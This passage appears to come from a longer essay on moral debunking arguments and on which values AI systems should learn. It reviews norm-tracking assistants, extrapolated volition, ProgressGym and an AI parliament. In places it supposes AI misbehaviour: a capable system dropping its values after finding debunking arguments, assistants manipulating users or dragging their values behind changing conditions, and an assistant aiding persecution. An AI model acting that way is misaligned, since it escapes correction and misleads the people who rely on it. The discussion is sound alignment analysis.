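In Nautilus' *Are We Cut Out for Universal Morality?*, the philosopher William FitzPatrick gives a more general answer. Someone who thinks it wrong to deny girls an education can argue that being a girl makes no difference to the ability to learn, and that missing school seriously harms girls. If these are good reasons, and she holds the belief because she recognises that they are, then selection does not fully explain her belief. People also do advanced physics with brains that did not evolve for it. A debunker can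 reply that physicists test many of their ideas against measurements, whereas people can test a moral reason only against other moral judgements, which may have the same origin.

This leaves realists and debunkers in something of a stalemate. But FitzPatrick agrees that a suspicious origin is a good reason to look at a belief more closely. His examples are favouring one's own group and policing other people's gender and sexuality in the name of morality.

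### Whether a cultural origin helps

Joyce's debunking argument assumes that natural selection produced morality, which Levy and Levy doubt in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. They point out that temptations other than cheating can also ruin people. Someone who doesn't feel like storing food for the winter may starve. If selection gave people a sense of moral duty to keep them cooperating, it should also have given them a sense that they ought to store food, and that falling temperatures are a reason to expect snow. Joyce would then have to distrust judgements about evidence as well, including his own that the evidence supports his argument.

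Levy and Levy also question whether people have a distinct moral sense that needs explaining. Early research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students suggested that American children distinguish moral rules from conventions at about age three. In some later studies, the distinction did not appear until the late teens, and adults in different cultures drew it in different places. In one study, people tended to think whether whipping or even slavery was wrong depended on what the authorities allowed.

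These findings are a serious problem for Joyce. Levy and Levy also reject Street's account of evolution, but her argument can work with a weaker one. Even if selection gave people only a few strong feelings, such as love for their children, and culture produced the rest of their morality, those feelings could still have pushed their values in a direction unrelated to the truth.

Even if moral beliefs come almost entirely from culture, a debunker can revise the argument's premises to say that cultural evolution spreads norms that win wars, please powerful people or are easy to copy, whether or not those norms are right. Levy and Levy think the argument is less distinctive without biology, because much of its force came from the apparent backing of an established science. That may be so, but a man who learns that he reveres his chief only because earlier chiefs whipped anyone who didn't has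 as much reason to reconsider as he would if the cause were genetic.

A cultural origin does make it hard to debunk all of morality at once, because people sometimes adopt a norm after hearing a good argument for it, and genes don't spread that way. A debunker therefore has to look at particular norms. Dale and Saad also find sweeping debunking arguments the least plausible. Philosophers have offered narrower arguments against retribution, selfishness and the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

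### What each process does to a value's support

The main question about a norm's history is whether the norm would have become common even if it were wrong. Suppose you give a norm a 50 per cent chance of being right before you know how popular it is. If it had an 80 per cent chance of becoming common if right and a 40 per cent chance if wrong, learning that it is common should raise your confidence to 67 per cent. If the chance was 80 per cent either way, learning that it is common should leave your confidence at 50 per cent.

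Debunking a norm by explaining its origin usually removes a reason for accepting it without giving a reason to reject it, so origin alone cannot refute a value. Popularity counts against a norm only if wrong norms spread more easily than right ones. For example, if right norms have a 40 per cent chance of becoming popular and wrong ones have an 80 per cent chance, learning that a norm is popular should lower your confidence that it is right from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

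When a norm spreads by winning conflicts, its success shows that it made a group strong. Courage helps Turkana warriors protect their companions and steal cattle, but a victory over the Samburu is no evidence that the Samburu deserved to lose their herds. Competition between groups also favours rules against stealing from fellow members, and people who want to keep their own animals have a good reason to accept those rules, however the rules spread. The treatment of outsiders is the suspicious part of such a morality, because their losses did nothing to stop it spreading.

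A norm that spread because it serves powerful people deserves more suspicion. The more a rule takes from others, the more its beneficiaries gain by promoting it, so unfair rules may well spread more easily than fair ones. Even then, the suspicion should fall on particular parts of a morality. Kurnai elders taught boys to live peaceably with their friends and to obey the old men. Boys with the power to refuse would probably have kept the first rule. Since old men know a lot about finding food, the boys might also have kept some of the second rule, though perhaps not all of it.

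Values that people profess in order to look good are often good values. People praise honesty to attract partners, and this works because partners benefit from honesty. Exaggerating these values is harder to defend. People may say that all lying is wrong because they would lose trust by admitting exceptions, or express more outrage than they feel because it wins approval. An AI learning from them then has reason to discount how strongly they state the value, but much less reason to conclude that honesty doesn't matter.

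Factual mistakes are the easiest to correct, because people can agree on the correction while disagreeing about almost everything else in ethics. If the only reason to keep peaches from pregnant women is a belief that peaches give children ringworm, evidence that they don't removes the reason for the rule. In a larger case described in *Human Values Are Contingent*, legislators disagreed about how far governments should control business, but once it was clear that leaded petrol damaged children's brains, they could agree that none of them wanted that damage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that facts can settle every dispute, and it is hard to imagine a measurement that would show how much a Kurnai boy owes his elders.

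A norm may be useful even if the reason people give for it is false. The taboo on moray eel in Madagascar may be an example. An AI system should therefore check whether such a norm has other benefits before dismissing it.

A system that treated a value's origin as decisive could be dangerous. Dale and Saad imagine training one to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling. The system might then reject people's special concern for their friends and families for the same reason. Hiding debunking arguments from it would probably fail, because a capable system could find them online or work them out itself. It might then change its values only after people had started to rely on it.

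Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. If a system ignores a good debunking argument, people can correct it later, but a bad argument could turn a safe system into a dangerous one. This is sensible advice for a system whose values are already tolerable, but it is less helpful for choosing a system's initial values.

### Proposals for what AI should learn

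Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and relied on "preferences" instead. As Dale and Saad point out, some humans are sadists, and humanity's moral record gives little reason to think that satisfying human preferences would be safe.

One proposal is to define human values as the preferences that nearly everyone shares because humans evolved to have them. These would include a liking for flowers and mild weather, love for one's children, and a sense of fairness. This definition is attractive partly because evolutionary theory also predicts which wants will lead people astray, such as their taste for sugar.

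The best objection is that humans also evolved to favour their own group, and concern for all of humanity is recent and unusual. Supporters reply that humans evolved the ability to override instincts that no longer serve them, and that in a world with nuclear weapons everyone's survival depends on everyone else. This is a good argument for wider concern, but it relies on facts about nuclear weapons and a judgement about what matters most. Somebody still has to decide which instincts to extend and which to override, and they can't do that from a list of shared instincts alone.

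Another possibility is for a system to learn the norms people hold now and keep up as they change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values and also influences them. Users move towards the values that suit current conditions at a rate *w*. The assistant updates its picture of the user at a rate λ, and pulls the user back towards that picture with a strength α. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values end up behind them by

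(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the gap is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. If α rises to 0.4, the gap is 0.2, five times what it would be without that influence. Users may not notice the gap, because an assistant that shares their outdated values still seems to understand them very well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap* and suggest that assistants should update faster, and influence users less, when users' values stop fitting their circumstances.

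If people in the model influence each other strongly enough, communities also lose most of their differences. Two groups whose best values are +1 and −1, for example, both end up near 0, which suits neither. Values that a developer builds into every assistant have a similar effect.

Faster updating deals with the delay, but it helps only if norms are changing for the better. In a society beginning to persecute a minority, an assistant that kept up with the norms would help with the persecution. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that the best-adapted values are morally best, and they accept that people may sometimes have a duty to resist their society. Their remedy also requires an assistant to identify which values suit the circumstances, which is a large part of what it was supposed to learn. The best defence of tracking norms is that it leaves moral change to people, whereas a system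 that refused to follow any norm it judged wrong would take that decision away from them.

An AI system could instead aim at the values people would hold on reflection, if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. One objection is that reflection starts from inherited values, so it may only make mistaken values more consistent without correcting them. But reflection can also remove mistakes. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after learning how evolution produced it.

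A more practical objection is that when a system tells a woman what she would think if she were wiser, she has no easy way to check whether it is right, mistaken or manipulating her. Defenders can answer that the system could leave the reflecting to people, supplying facts and arguments from several sides and acting only on conclusions people reach themselves. That would be slower, and people might still reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first.

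In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI should learn from how morality has changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of that time. They scored the models' values on 19 scales, using the models' answers to 5,104 questions. An AI system then goes through the centuries in order. Three tests measure how closely it follows values as they change, how well it anticipates later values, and whether it speeds up or holds back change when it also influences the people it learns from.

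Projecting past trends forward did not clearly improve predictions. In the test of anticipating later values, the best projection scored 29.5 with one type of training, against 23.3 for a method that simply kept up with each century. With another type of training, it scored slightly lower than that method, at 31.3 against 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English, and the historical models seem to reflect the values of their time only to a limited extent.

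A deeper problem is that a system scores well on the second and third tests by getting close to later values, as if later values were always better. In the texts, the emphasis on religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls sharply after the seventeenth. A system that projected this trend would treat the decline of religion as moral progress, which many believers would dispute. Qiu and colleagues could reply that they want AI to learn how moral progress happens, not just which way opinion moved. A system might learn, for example, that people often improved their views after listening to those they had harmed. But it would first need a way to tell improvements from other changes, which it can't do from dates alone.

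To avoid relying on any single view, Dale and Saad propose giving power to a *parliament* of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. A misleading argument may convince a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, but not a member who believes some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Dale and Saad suggest testing the parliament by giving it fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved, then asking it to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes if at least one member votes no.

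How much protection this gives depends on how different the members are. Suppose each of three members wrongly supports a harmful act 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will support it 0.1 per cent of the time. If they make half of their mistakes together, all three will support it about 5 per cent of the time, roughly fifty times as often. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 trained to hold different views, and copies of one model may well share many blind spots. Developers could reduce this overlap by building the members from different models and data, although models that learn from similar human writing may still share some mistakes.

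A parliament that needs wide agreement will also often do nothing. Dale and Saad accept that this makes it unsuitable for driving on a motorway, where hesitating can kill people. They think people can correct a failure to act in most other cases.

### The widening of moral concern

Over the last few centuries, many societies have extended moral concern to people they once excluded, such as slaves and foreigners, and to some extent to animals. Most people now regard this as an improvement. This change is a hard test for any proposal about what AI should learn, because a system built in an earlier period could easily have learned the morality of its time and helped to preserve it.

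If an AI system built in a slave-trading port in 1750 had learned shared evolved psychology, it would have found both pity for people in pain and indifference to outsiders. If it had tracked local norms, it would have helped run the trade until its users changed their minds, and might have delayed that change. Projecting past trends would have given it little reason to expect abolition. A parliament whose members shared the assumptions of the time would probably not have agreed to oppose slavery, and any later correction would have come too late for people who had already died as slaves.

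Relying on reflection works somewhat better, because many slave traders would have found it hard to defend their business after listening to the people they sold. But a system designed to learn only the traders' considered opinions might never have asked the slaves for theirs.

People also disagree about whether humans can sustain such wide concern. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small competing groups and is badly suited to global problems. They argue that humanity may need biomedical means to improve it. Some conservatives accept a similar account of human nature but conclude that societies should not expect inclusive morality to last.

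Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think human nature is more flexible. In their view, people evolved to be inclusive when they feel safe and hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened. They compare this to water fleas, which grow armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators. Inclusive morality can then flourish where institutions keep people secure, and may collapse when people become frightened. FitzPatrick finds some grounds for cautious optimism in this theory, but warns that imagined threats have the same effect as real ones, so a demagogue can make people less inclusive even when there is no danger.

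Moral concern has widened much faster than genes can change, which is strong evidence against a fixed limit but weaker evidence for the particular triggers that Buchanan and Powell propose. Cross-cultural research has cast doubt on whether competition and the risk of disease make people favour their own group. Their theory also assumes that groups often fought each other while human psychology was evolving, but archaeologists have not found evidence of widespread fighting from that time. Scarcity could equally have encouraged neighbouring groups to help each other.

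If Buchanan and Powell are right, an AI would learn different values from the same people in a frightening year than in a peaceful one. Averaging the two sets of values would not settle which to act on. If people later felt ashamed of what they said when they were afraid, the AI would have a reason to prefer the values from the peaceful year, but that reason again depends on what people think on reflection.

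The end of slavery is the most familiar example of widening concern, and its causes are disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares partly credit the Christian belief that all people are equal before God. They would like to think that people could have come to oppose slavery without that belief, but they suspect that moral progress was more fragile than that. They add that nobody yet knows whether a society can keep caring about everyone for a century or two unless its members deeply believe in a universalist religion.

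This is only one reading of the history. Christians had held this belief for centuries while some of them owned slaves, and slaveholders quoted the Bible to defend slavery, so the belief cannot have been enough by itself. Enslaved people also fought for their freedom, most successfully in Haiti, and many abolitionists appealed to natural rights as well as scripture. Millidge, who attributes wider concern mostly to reasoning and argument, would presumably give religion a smaller role.

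If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the history, an atheist would have to say that opposition to slavery spread partly because of a mistaken belief about God. Few atheists see this as a reason to reconsider their opposition, because they can point to the harm slavery does to enslaved people. An AI system that had learned only the religious reason would have no objection to slavery in a society that had stopped believing in God.
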